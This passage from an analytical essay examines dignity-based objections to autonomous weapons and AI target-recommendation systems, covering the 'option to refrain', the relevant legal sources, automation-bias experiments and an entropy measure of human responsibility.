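If a general's choice is enough, an autonomous weapon may not remove human choice. Heller regards the weapon as a tool and gives the example of a rule, chosen by people, to fire if a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise to keep searching. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) similarly concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Sparrow (2016) thinks the case for prohibition is strong enough, but concedes in *Robots and respect* that if the weapon is only the means by which the people who order it into action kill, then whether it shows disrespect for the enemy depends largely on convention.

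Shany and Shereshevsky raise this problem themselves against other dignity objections, saying it is not clear what morally separates a soldier's decision to fire from the decisions of the people who programmed and deployed the weapon. *Programmed to Obey* deals with the problem in its own argument mostly through its definition of meaningful human control, which requires that a person can intervene in the targeting decision at some point while the system is engaging a target. Approving a machine's recommendation meets this definition but programming and launching the weapon do not, which is one reason the paper treats decision support more leniently.

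The example of the 100 targets suggests a better answer. The commander could have spared all 100 by keeping the weapon on the ground, but could not have chosen to spare only the eight. At launch, nobody was bathing and the three mourners had not yet lost their friend. Many reasons for sparing someone appear only when that person comes into view, and a commander who chose hours earlier had no chance to act on them.

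This answer also helps with the objection that some ordinary weapons leave no room for a last-minute reprieve, which is Shany and Shereshevsky's complaint about autonomous weapons. Nobody can call back an artillery shell once it has been fired. Heller adds the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within its range after a helicopter releases it.

Leveringhaus considers the similar case of high-altitude bombing and replies that the crew still has to decide whether to push the button, whereas an autonomous weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. This reply is not quite enough, because the person who launches an autonomous weapon pushes a button too. The difference is one of degree, as with the other dignity objections, because many more new reasons for mercy can arise during a drone's long patrol than in the minute or so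 before a shell lands. On this view, long-range torpedoes and sea mines partly share the fault. Leveringhaus accepts a similar conclusion, saying that many established weapons may be more troubling than people commonly assume.

### Authorship and fate

The argument from agency starts with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life, shaping it through successive decisions. Shany and Shereshevsky believe that a dignified life includes this authorship and a sense that one's fate is not fixed from outside. They apply the idea to both sides of an attack. Soldiers who can decide not to fire remain more than their role in the war, and the people they are targeting can hope that they will decide not to. *Programmed to Obey* argues that once an autonomous weapon has replaced the soldier, neither the person who deploys it nor the person who faces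 it can reasonably believe that a different outcome is still possible.

Raz's idea fits the attacker better than the target. If an officer spares the water carrier, the officer is the author of that decision, and the water carrier is only lucky to have faced that officer. The water carrier's own best chance of changing the outcome is to surrender, and a drone operating lawfully would have to hold fire if he did. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore go too far when they write that autonomous weapons deny the targeted person any meaningful opportunity to alter the course of events. He may not notice the drone in time to surrender, but the same is true of a sniper.

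Even on the attacking side, the loss is not obvious. The soldier whom the drone replaces is somewhere else, perhaps relieved not to be killing anyone, and it is hard to say which part of his life he no longer shapes. The claim is more convincing when applied to a whole army. If its members never again face a particular enemy and decide whether to fire, they lose a kind of decision that has let soldiers like Orwell keep some distance from the war they were fighting.

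The authors' argument about the target relies more on belief than on authorship. They say that a dignified life requires believing that nobody's story follows a script, and they cite the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who argues that belief in free will is essential whether or not free will exists. But as Heller points out, the victim of a missile or shell cannot know whether a human or a machine fired it. Someone targeted by an autonomous weapon may still hope that a human will relent, while someone watched by a merciful pilot may have given up hope. The harm to belief must therefore fall on everyone who lives through a war in which they know such weapons are common, including people no weapon ever selects.

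Heller also reports the suggestion that a human killer can make death worse, because the victim may feel anguish that the killer could take pity and does not. Neither this claim nor the opposite claim about hope is supported by much evidence about what people under attack feel.

Calling the outcome predetermined is also odd, because Leveringhaus and Heyns both regard autonomous weapons as less predictable than simpler automatic ones, and the person who launches one often cannot say whom it will kill. The outcome is settled only in the sense that no person will reconsider after the launch.

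A variation on the example separates these two ideas. In it, engineers add a random-number generator so that the weapon spares eight in every 100 lawful targets. Each enemy soldier has, on average, the same chance of survival as he had against the human crews, and his fate is just as open, but few people would think that this had restored his dignity. So an open future cannot be all that matters, and the value must lie in having a person make the choice.

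That is a problem for authors who think a whim is enough, since a whim can look much like a random number. They could reply that the whim at least belongs to someone who could have acted on a reason and can wonder afterwards whether it was right. This reply seems fair, but it makes the argument depend on the human capacity to respond to reasons. The soldier then needs to know something about the person being targeted, because someone who sees only a dot on a map has no reasons to respond to.

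### Programmed restraint and human cruelty

Programming a machine to spare people at random is a poor way to build in restraint, and armies could find better ones. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that if machines could refrain from lawful attacks as people do, the argument from the structure of the law would weaken. They are less sure that the argument from agency would, because the machine's restraint would itself be programmed. They see few signs that states plan to build such machines, and they warn that a machine that imitated human behaviour might also imitate the excesses that come from fear and hatred.

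But a machine can be programmed to hold fire without imitating anyone. Armies already issue rules of engagement, which set out when their own troops may use force and can be stricter than the law. An army could give a weapon similar rules, extending Zając's proposal about child soldiers to people who are bathing or burying the dead. If the sensors could recognize these activities, the rules would save five of the eight people in the example. They would also save other bathers and mourners whom the human crews would have fired on. A machine that attacks every lawful target does so because someone set it to, so the argument from the structure of the law is an objection to that setting, not to autonomy itself.

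Headquarters could withdraw the programmed rule about bathers from every weapon with a single message, whereas a commander of human crews would have to overcome each soldier's reluctance separately and might fail with some of them. This is a reason to leave the option not to fire with many people, even if a well-programmed machine would normally spare more enemies.

The same independence allows soldiers to do worse than their orders. Heller insists that anyone who counts the lives saved by compassion must also count the civilians whom soldiers kill deliberately. In 2023 he cited a list of 20 conflict locations where more than 1,000 civilians a year were dying in this way. If the battalion's crews spare eight lawful targets but kill ten civilians out of anger or panic, and the autonomous weapon kills no civilians, anyone who simply counts lives will prefer the weapon.

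Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they value choice itself and do not claim that human feelings reduce suffering overall. This answer defends the argument from agency, but it is a weaker defense of the argument from the structure of the law. That argument matters largely because using less force than the law permits reduces death and pain, so if they count the eight soldiers, they must also count the ten civilians.

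They could add that the law treats the two freedoms differently, because it allows soldiers to spare an enemy and forbids them to murder a civilian. A society can consistently value mercy and punish murder, but it cannot recruit soldiers who are capable only of mercy. Heller's numbers also have a weakness, since many massacres happen because leaders want them. He replies that engineers could build the laws of war into a weapon so that commanders could not override them, but a government that intended a massacre would have little reason to buy such a weapon.

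### What could outweigh the loss of choice

The other caveat is that Shany and Shereshevsky do not call for an absolute ban. They say that greatly reducing suffering might justify the loss of human choice, if autonomous weapons followed the law well enough to achieve that. They cite work on threshold deontology, the view that moral constraints apply unless the stakes are high enough to override them. In *Programmed to Obey* they conclude that a state should have to make a strong case that a weapon would improve compliance with the law enough to compensate for the loss of human choice. They suggest that the natural place to do this is the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

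They do not say where the threshold lies, so their argument does not settle whether the example meets it. There, the autonomous weapon kills eight more enemy soldiers and ten fewer civilians. Many people would say that is enough, because civilians have a claim to protection that soldiers lack. They might hesitate if the weapon killed eight more soldiers to save one civilian, or if its advantage existed only in the manufacturer's tests.

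The concession is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to dignity. Leveringhaus likewise says that his argument only raises the bar for autonomous weapons, but he can say so easily because he does not rely on dignity. He points out that moral theories that forbid some acts whatever their results do not let anyone trade dignity for better overall consequences, so objections from dignity are stronger than his own if they succeed. Shany and Shereshevsky want the moral standing of dignity but also the freedom to trade it for better consequences. They can have both only if they treat dignity as one weighty interest among others, which is much less than the inviolable status that Kant's followers give it.

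### The legal footing

No treaty expressly requires that a person be able to call off each attack, so Shany and Shereshevsky look for support in more general rules. One is the Martens clause, which comes from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. For cases the treaties do not cover, it invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". If human choice helps keep war humane, the clause might supply the requirement.

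Scholars disagree about how much the clause can do. A gap in the rules may simply mean that the weapon is lawful, since the International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that a weapon does not need specific authorization to be lawful. *Programmed to Obey* discusses a discouraging precedent, the guidance the Red Cross published in 2009, which drew on humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. The duty would have required soldiers to capture some of Walzer's bathers instead of killing them, but important states and commentators largely rejected it. The paper also raises the concern that loose appeals to humanity would invite equally loose appeals to military necessity, which governments could use to justify more harm.

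They consider human rights law more promising. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the arbitrary taking of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted the article in General Comment 36, published in 2019, when Heyns and Shany were both members. The committee wrote that the right to life includes a life with dignity, and that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. In its view, states should not develop and operate such weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life.

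General comments are influential interpretations, but they do not bind states, and this one does not mention the freedom to refrain. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it calls for states to assess the weapons without prescribing the result. They also have to explain why human rights law should apply on the battlefield. When it conflicts with international humanitarian law, the more specific law usually prevails, and for attacks in war that is normally humanitarian law. They answer that humanitarian law does not address the effect of autonomous weapons on dignity, just as it barely addresses data protection, so human rights law is the more specific law on this point.

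A government that wants the weapons can read the same silence as permission. It can also point out that states have almost never applied human rights law to targeting decisions in combat, and that the experts' report of September 2026 covers only the laws of war. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to write a new rule requiring meaningful human control, but they turn to existing law because they think waiting for a new rule is too risky.

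## The case that decision support leaves this freedom intact

Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons because nobody can decide at the last moment to spare a lawful target. The last part of *Programmed to Obey* concludes that this objection does not apply to software that only recommends targets, because a person can still make that decision. Shany repeated the point in an April 2026 interview, Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He saw "a big difference" for human dignity between a weapon that kills by itself and a system whose user can accept that a target is lawful and still decline to attack it.

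The two authors reach this conclusion even though they accept much of what critics say about how people use such software. They assume that operators defer heavily to it, though they call this assumption questionable because experiments on deference have given mixed results. In their example, a commander in heavy fighting is unlikely to question software that reports a weapons cache in a residential building and gives its level of certainty that no civilians are inside. They also assume, as they did for autonomous weapons, that the software applies the main rules of the laws of war at least as well as people do.

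Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons offend dignity because they remove the human option to refrain from a lawful attack.
2. People who defer to decision support defer to it about whether a target is lawful.
3. Accepting that a target is lawful leaves open whether to attack it.
4. The person deciding needs only a formal ability to say no, however strong the pressure to say yes.
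5. Decision support leaves its users that ability, and it leaves the people they target some hope.

If all five steps hold, the choice argument gives no reason to object to decision support, but the systems may still be unacceptable for other reasons. *Programmed to Obey* says that their legality depends mostly on whether they are accurate and whether people can adequately check what they produce, and it does not claim that either is true. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want to ban a particular system because it marks too many civilians as fighters.

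### Deferring about the law

British targeting doctrine separates the question of whether a strike would comply with international law from the question of whether forces should carry it out. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the legal adviser considers the first and the policy adviser the second. The article gives the hypothetical example of a senior enemy commander in a compound. Killing him would be lawful, but he is in talks with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and a strike would almost certainly end those talks. An officer could accept a machine's identification of the commander and its estimate of civilian harm, and still decide not to strike.

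But a nomination usually contains more than a finding of law. Shany himself told Software Engineering Daily that these systems recommend which targets to engage and which weapons to use. An operator who trusts such a system is trusting its advice to attack a particular man with a particular missile, which is much more than agreeing that the attack is legal. Dividing the work between advisers can also endanger the target, because the operator may assume that somebody at headquarters has already decided the strike should happen, while headquarters assumes the operator will hold fire if something seems wrong.

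*Programmed to Obey* argues that choosing to follow a machine can itself be an exercise of agency, even for operators who defer about everything. A patient who always takes the doctor's advice is still making decisions about treatment. This seems right for an operator who knows she could decline and has some reason to follow the advice. The argument is less convincing for automation bias, which often affects people without their noticing, because an operator who no longer sees the machine's nominations as proposals has not chosen to defer to them.

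### Formal and effective options

Shany and Shereshevsky's other reason would apply even to a hurried operator. They ask whether a person has the formal ability to choose, not how free the choice is from outside pressure. Soldiers have always made decisions under pressure, including pressure from their comrades to break the law, and courts still hold them criminally responsible. If frightened soldiers have enough agency to deserve punishment, a hurried operator has enough to satisfy the choice argument. In their summary of the article, Shany and Shereshevsky add that even constrained choices that fall short of meaningful human control could be enough for dignity.

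They have good reason to set the standard so low. If dignity required a calm and well-informed decision, a great deal of killing by human soldiers would violate it, and the choice argument would no longer apply only to autonomous weapons.

A person has a formal option to refrain if she is authorised and technically able to say no. (It is a separate question whether a button that stops an attack already under way gives its user this option.) She has an effective option if she can also use it. For that, she needs time to consider the target, information that could give her a reason to spare him, and authority to act on that reason. The consequences of refusing must also be ones an ordinary person could bear.

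Critics of decision support usually have something like the effective option in mind. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, warns that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". It asks whether the person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze includes similar abilities in her definition of agency, such as being able to understand and reasonably foresee the system's effects. Shany and Shereshevsky find agency in a bare power to refuse and Nadibaidze does not, partly because they define the word differently.

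An invented operator on a night shift sees the water carrier on her screen as a reference number, a score of 91, a position on a map and a short video clip, above two buttons marked Approve and Reject. The night has been quiet, the clip shows him with his buckets, her orders leave the decision to her, and nobody will mind if she lets him go. Her option to reject is effective. It might not be if any of these circumstances changed, even with the Reject button still on the screen.

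An operator might receive forty nominations at once, with an order to clear them in ten minutes. She can press Reject as quickly as Approve, but 15 seconds per man leaves her no time to watch the clips. On a quiet night, she might have time but no clip, because the system located the man by his phone. She could then study the score and the map for an hour and see nothing that might move her to pity him.

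The button might give her less authority than it appears to. Suppose her instructions let her reject a target only for mistaken identity, excessive civilian harm or a technical fault, and the software makes her choose one from a menu. She is still authorised to reject the target, but she would have to give a false reason if she wanted to spare the man because he is fetching water.

Finally, her instructions might leave everything to her judgement while her superiors count her approvals. Everybody on the shift might also remember the operator who let a man go and was blamed when that man killed two of their own side. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points out that an operator who overrides the system takes the blame personally if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame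 the machine.

Military law can make refusing to attack riskier still, even for someone who disobeys no order. Article 99 of the American military code, which appears in FindLaw's *Misbehavior before the enemy*, covers anyone who wilfully fails to do their utmost to engage or destroy enemy troops whom it is their duty to engage. The maximum penalty is death. The offence must take place before or in the presence of the enemy, so an operator far from the front might fall outside the article. She also has no duty to attack the water carrier if her commander has really left the decision to her. The risk she takes by refusing therefore depends largely on how clearly her army has permitted it.

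### What the screen leaves out

Orwell could see the runner and his trousers, which was all the information he needed. A targeting system that detected the same man might have reported a probable combatant moving along a trench, with a score and a grid reference. The report would have been correct but would have left out the detail that made Orwell hold back.

Villar, who researches international law at the University of Aberdeen, raises a more general version of this worry in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. The title refers to the AI company Anthropic, which in February 2026 declined to let its models be part of fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks this kind of red line puts too much faith in the presence of a human who authorises the attack. She distinguishes control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from judgement, which requires someone to analyse the particular circumstances.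 She argues that decision support can weaken judgement as much as autonomous weapons do. An algorithm picks out the features it has classified as relevant, correlates them and gives the operator a finished target profile. The profile lacks the context that gave the data its meaning, so the operator's approval becomes a "nominal input".

Villar asks whether operators can judge that a target is lawful, for instance whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment. Shany and Shereshevsky have set that question aside, so they could accept her account and reply that the operator remains free to spare the man in the profile. But a slightly modified version of her objection also applies to their argument, because the details that settle whether a civilian is fighting are often the same ones that might move someone to spare a soldier. If the profile omits what the man is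 carrying, the operator cannot use that fact for either purpose.

Villar accepts that software can present information and leave people to draw their own conclusions, and a better reply starts there. Engineers could attach the video, the intercepted messages and the analysts' doubts to every nomination. An operator with good drone footage may see far more of the target than an artillery crew did. Some reasons for sparing a man also do not depend on seeing him. For example, an operator who knows that a ceasefire begins at dawn may decide that one more death is pointless. On this reply, Villar has found a fault in some designs that better ones could avoid.

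The better designs would have to put the context where people will look. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a habit of treating the information in front of us as all there is, and Amoroso and colleagues apply this idea to target lists. An operator who has to open another window to find the video may never think to do so. A January article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that military doctrine should require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets and uncertainty, even if this slows decisions. Without such a rule, it warns, the software "silently" precludes the commander's judgement rather than overriding it.

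### The pace of nominations

Speed threatens an operator's freedom not to strike, even when the screen shows all the information. The international lawyers Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, argue that the rate at which these systems nominate targets and the complexity of the data may make human judgement impossible or "de facto, meaningless". They cite a report that Israeli forces went from about 50 targets a year to more than 100 a day. People are more likely to defer to a machine under stress and time pressure. Bo and Dorsey also expect longer target lists to lead to more strikes because of action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better.

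Action bias is the more serious problem for the choice argument because it affects whether to attack, the question that Shany and Shereshevsky say deference leaves open. An operator may be right that the water carrier is a lawful target and still feel that leaving him alone would be failing at her job. If so, pressure from the system affects her decision whether to attack as well as her judgment of whether the attack is legal.

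Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that operators increasingly ratify outputs when they should be questioning the underlying intelligence. In their view, the delays in older targeting processes, which armies tend to treat as waste, give people time to verify, doubt and assess the law. They are writing about legal compliance, but a person who might spare someone needs that time too. Charli Carpenter, whom Nadibaidze quotes, similarly fears that AI will make "human decision-making too robotic" even if it replaces nobody.

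The number of strikes can be a poor guide to the time available for each decision. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes one team decides on every strike in turn. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each decision.

Defenders of decision support can point out that mercy is often quick. Orwell had only moments, and the time is mostly spent checking that the target is lawful, which the choice argument assumes someone or something has done properly. This reply works only if the operator sees what Orwell saw. A more important reply is that commanders set the pace. Bo and Dorsey themselves say that rapid decisions raise concerns whether or not an army uses AI, and they recommend "tactical patience", which means waiting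 to see more and develop more options. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently scarce, as when a nuclear missile will land within half an hour of its launch, and scarcity that superiors create by making people keep up with the machine.

An army could use the same software to process its data faster and give the time saved to the people who decide. The War on the Rocks article that calculates the 86 seconds suggests going further and using AI to improve oversight. A program could flag that a strike would offend an ally, or act as a "red team" that looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. Such a program would improve the option to refrain by giving the operator reasons to choose it.

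This reply refutes the claim that fast software must leave people with an empty choice. It is less reassuring about what armies will do, because, as Woodcock and Dorsey observe, speed and scale are major incentives for buying the software. The time saving is not guaranteed either. In the nuclear case, Amoroso and colleagues argue that people would need extra time to check the machine's warning, which could use up all the time the machine had saved. A commander can also turn an effective option into a merely formal one by raising the number of nominations per shift, even if the software stays the same.

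### What criminal responsibility proves

The claim that a formal option is enough relies heavily on a comparison with criminal responsibility. *Programmed to Obey* uses the comparison to show that society values agency and recognises it even in people under severe constraint. But a guilty verdict is a finding about the person who killed. A court that convicts a soldier of murder concludes that he could have held back, and nobody would infer from this that he had treated his victim with dignity. So being able to choose may be necessary for respecting the target, but it is hardly sufficient.

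Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that they object to autonomous weapons because this necessary element is missing. That would be consistent, but it would support only the more modest conclusion that decision support avoids one way of offending dignity. In the interview with Software Engineering Daily, Shany also seemed to ask for more than a power to refuse, saying that people who take lives in war have to weigh the value of those lives in the process. An operator with 15 seconds and a map reference has the power to refuse, but she may not have weighed the value of those lives at all.

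The comparison also conflates two kinds of refusal. Courts punish soldiers for unlawful killings, and the law supports a soldier who resists pressure to shoot a prisoner. But nobody prosecutes a soldier for killing a lawful target, and a soldier who declines to kill one may face a court-martial. We can reasonably expect people to resist a great deal of pressure to commit murder, but that does not establish how much pressure a person can be under and still have a real opportunity to show mercy.

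Criminal law also considers more than whether a person was physically able to refuse. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, excludes responsibility for some acts that people commit under threat of imminent death, even though they could physically have refused. Ordinary workplace pressure on an operator falls far short of that threshold, so she would remain responsible.

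Shany told Software Engineering Daily that it will be "almost impossible" to hold anyone accountable for violations committed through AI systems, which raises another difficulty for the comparison. Prosecutors of a war crime have to show that the accused knew a certain outcome would follow, or at least was highly likely, and an operator who does not understand the software may not know that it has picked out a civilian. If he is right, criminal responsibility is a poor sign of agency among the people the comparison is meant to cover.

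The two positions can be partly reconciled. An operator who approves a strike on the water carrier knows that it will probably kill him, but she cannot tell from the system whether he is really a soldier. The choice argument assumes that he is, so her ignorance of the software does not stop her from choosing to kill him or let him live. It does mean that she may never learn facts about him that could have changed her mind.

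### Hope and false belief

Finally, the argument holds that the target keeps some hope because a soldier has to approve the attack. Heyns set a similarly low standard, asking only that people have some way to appeal to the enemy's humanity, "futile or not".

Suppose the water carrier believes an officer watches each man on the screen and thinks about him before deciding. In fact, the operator has no video, has only 15 seconds to decide, and has approved the last 400 nominations without pausing. His hope rests on a false idea of how approval works. If false hope were enough for dignity, an army could satisfy the requirement for its autonomous weapons by falsely announcing that an officer approves every strike. *Programmed to Obey* is open to this objection because it makes dignity depend partly on what people believe.

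One reasonable reply is that hope needs only a possibility. The operator really could press Reject, so the man's belief that someone might spare him is true, even if he is mistaken about the details. The same belief about an autonomous weapon would be false. This does separate the two cases, but the example of the weapon that spared people at random showed that a bare chance of survival does little for dignity. An operator who knows nothing about the man might spare him on a whim or by pressing the wrong button, and the man's chances might be far worse than the eight in 100 that weapon gave. The more valuable hope is that somebody might notice a reason to let him live, and he has good grounds for that hope only if the operator's option is effective.

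### From 100 targets to 1,000

The argument so far applies to one nomination at a time. In the example of the battalion, 100 enemy soldiers came within range over a month, and human crews attacked 92 and spared eight. Now suppose that 1,000 enemy soldiers, all lawful targets, were within range all along and the crews had found only 100 of them. Decision support finds the rest, and the battalion has enough missiles to attack all 1,000. The crews might still spare 8 per cent of the people they find, or the longer list might wear them down until they spare only 2 per cent.

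| Arrangement | Found | Attacked | Spared by choice | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews without the software | 100 | 92 | 8 | 900 |
| Crews with the software, sparing 8 per cent | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 0 |
| Crews with the software, sparing 2 per cent | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapon with the same software | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the crews are as merciful as before, the software reduces the number of enemy soldiers who survive the month from 908 to 80. An autonomous weapon in place of the crews would kill those 80 too, but most of the additional deaths come from finding more people, which both kinds of system can do.

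*Programmed to Obey* acknowledges in a footnote that target identification software can multiply the number of targets, and that suffering could increase greatly if nothing prevents forces from attacking every lawful one. But both of the reasons Shany and Shereshevsky give for treating decision support differently concern agency, so they answer only one of their two arguments against autonomous weapons. Their other argument, from the structure of the law, values the permission to attack in large part because it can keep harm from reaching the limit of what the law allows. In this example, the permission remains a permission because the crews may still refuse, but harm rises almost to that limit.

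The 900 soldiers whom nobody found arguably didn't benefit from restraint, because they survived through luck and bad reconnaissance, not because anyone decided to spare them. Nominating someone as a target also doesn't kill them by itself. If the battalion has only 92 missiles that each kill one person, no more than 92 people will die however long the list becomes, and commanders can use the longer list to choose the most dangerous people.

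However, a refusal achieves less when there are more nominations than missiles. An operator who spares the water carrier then frees a missile for the next man on the list, so she changes who dies but not how many. An Israeli intelligence officer whom Bo and Dorsey quote described a similar experience with Lavender, saying that "the targets never end" and that if one attack did not happen, people moved on to the next.

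Whether this offends dignity depends on what dignity protects. If it concerns each choice, crews who still spare 8 per cent have done nothing worse than before, and 80 people are alive because a human being decided to let them live, up from eight. If it concerns the total amount of restraint in a war, the same result is a disaster. In this debate, dignity fits individual choices better, because it refers to a worth that each person has. Using software to find nine other men as well does not wrong the water carrier any more. The additional deaths are a serious reason to worry about decision support, but that worry concerns suffering and the scale of war, and it would apply equally to any large improvement in reconnaissance.

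The fall from 8 to 2 per cent is harder to dismiss as a matter of scale. At the old rate, another 60 of the 1,000 would have lived. An operator could have pressed Reject for each of those 60 people, so by the formal standard they have lost nothing. By the effective standard, whether they have lost anything depends on why the rate fell. The operators might have had fewer reasons to spare anyone because the software mostly finds men at gun positions and few who are bathing or burying a friend.

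But the refusal rate might also fall because fewer people handle each case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that American units using Maven performed about as well with 20 people as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Support staff do not normally approve strikes, but an analyst who has watched a man for several days may notice that he looks about fifteen and mention it to someone who does. If the 60 died because nobody was left to notice such things, or because the operators had no time to look or were afraid to refuse, they lost the kind of chance that Orwell gave the runner. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. An investigator would also have to find out what the operators saw, how long they had, and what happened to colleagues who said no.

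## Experiments on people who receive machine recommendations

An experimenter can control what people see, how long they have to decide and the consequences of rejecting a machine's advice, and then count how often they reject it. Researchers studying a real war can rarely do this. Several teams have run such experiments with simulated military tasks, though most participants were civilians and the tasks mainly involved telling friend from enemy.

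### Cadets and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and some features obscured. In most rounds, after the cadet answered, an adviser offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

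The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, their statistical model predicts 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

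The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is reliable. The figure probably overstates the aversion, because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change when the AI agreed. The analysis seems to include such cases, since it covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

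West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. This is how people should behave if they are weighing the grounds for trust. The researchers think the cadets' training may explain this behavior, but they cannot show it, because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets knew more about AI, answered three years later and were mostly men. An army could also undo the benefit by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Operators would then make the same errors without being biased themselves.

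Horowitz and Kahn had already published an article from the 2022 survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They wrote that research on how AI influences decisions in international politics had so far focused mainly on crises that might escalate, the subject of a 2022 article by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers less often than people who had identified none.

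These rates measure reliance, which was not always a mistake because much of the advice was correct. They still suggest that an army that gives its operators a short course on a new system might make them defer to it more than if they had no training.

### A robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in a harder task. Participants flew 12 simulated drone missions. In each, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, participants chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but participants did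 not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online did so 67 per cent of the time. Participants almost never changed their minds when the robot agreed. In the first experiment, they were right 72 per cent of the time before they heard from the robot and 54 per cent of the time after it disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

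Participants mostly deferred to the robot when they were unsure of themselves and thought it was competent. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and a humanlike manner made participants defer only a few percentage points more often.

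The gap between the cadets' 8 per cent and these rates arises partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine's answer contradicted the participant's. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the students had only a fading memory against which to check the robot's answer. An operator with a clear video of the water carrier is in a position closer to the cadets'. If the software has selected him from his phone records, her position is closer to the students', and she may have even less information than they did.

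Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should use trained personnel. Real systems also do better than chance, but that may not make people more careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reported that people make more errors by deferring to a machine when it is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on teams of people and AI, participants in a drone-operator scenario also accepted an AI's advice more readily when it kept to ethical principles. The choice argument assumes a machine that obeys the law, and people may be least likely to question that kind of machine.

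### How much of the decision is the person's

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to calculate how much a person adds to a decision that a machine has helped to make. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of one bit, and a choice whose result is certain has an entropy of zero. Their measure is

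Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is what the person does and Y is what the machine recommends. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's action, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation.

Suppose software examines 100 people and recommends attacking 50 and leaving the other 50 alone. The operator follows the recommendation for 45 people in each group and does the opposite for the remaining five.

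1. She attacks 45 + 5 = 50 people out of 100. Without the recommendation, her action is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(X) = 1 bit.
2. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 0.9 chance that she follows it and a 0.1 chance that she does not. So H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.
3. Her responsibility is 0.47 / 1, or 47 per cent.

Her responsibility would be zero if she had followed every recommendation, and 100 per cent if her actions had been unrelated to the recommendations. It also depends on how many people the software rules out. If the software nominates 100 people out of 1,000, and she approves 92 of them and attacks nobody else, her responsibility is only about 9 per cent.

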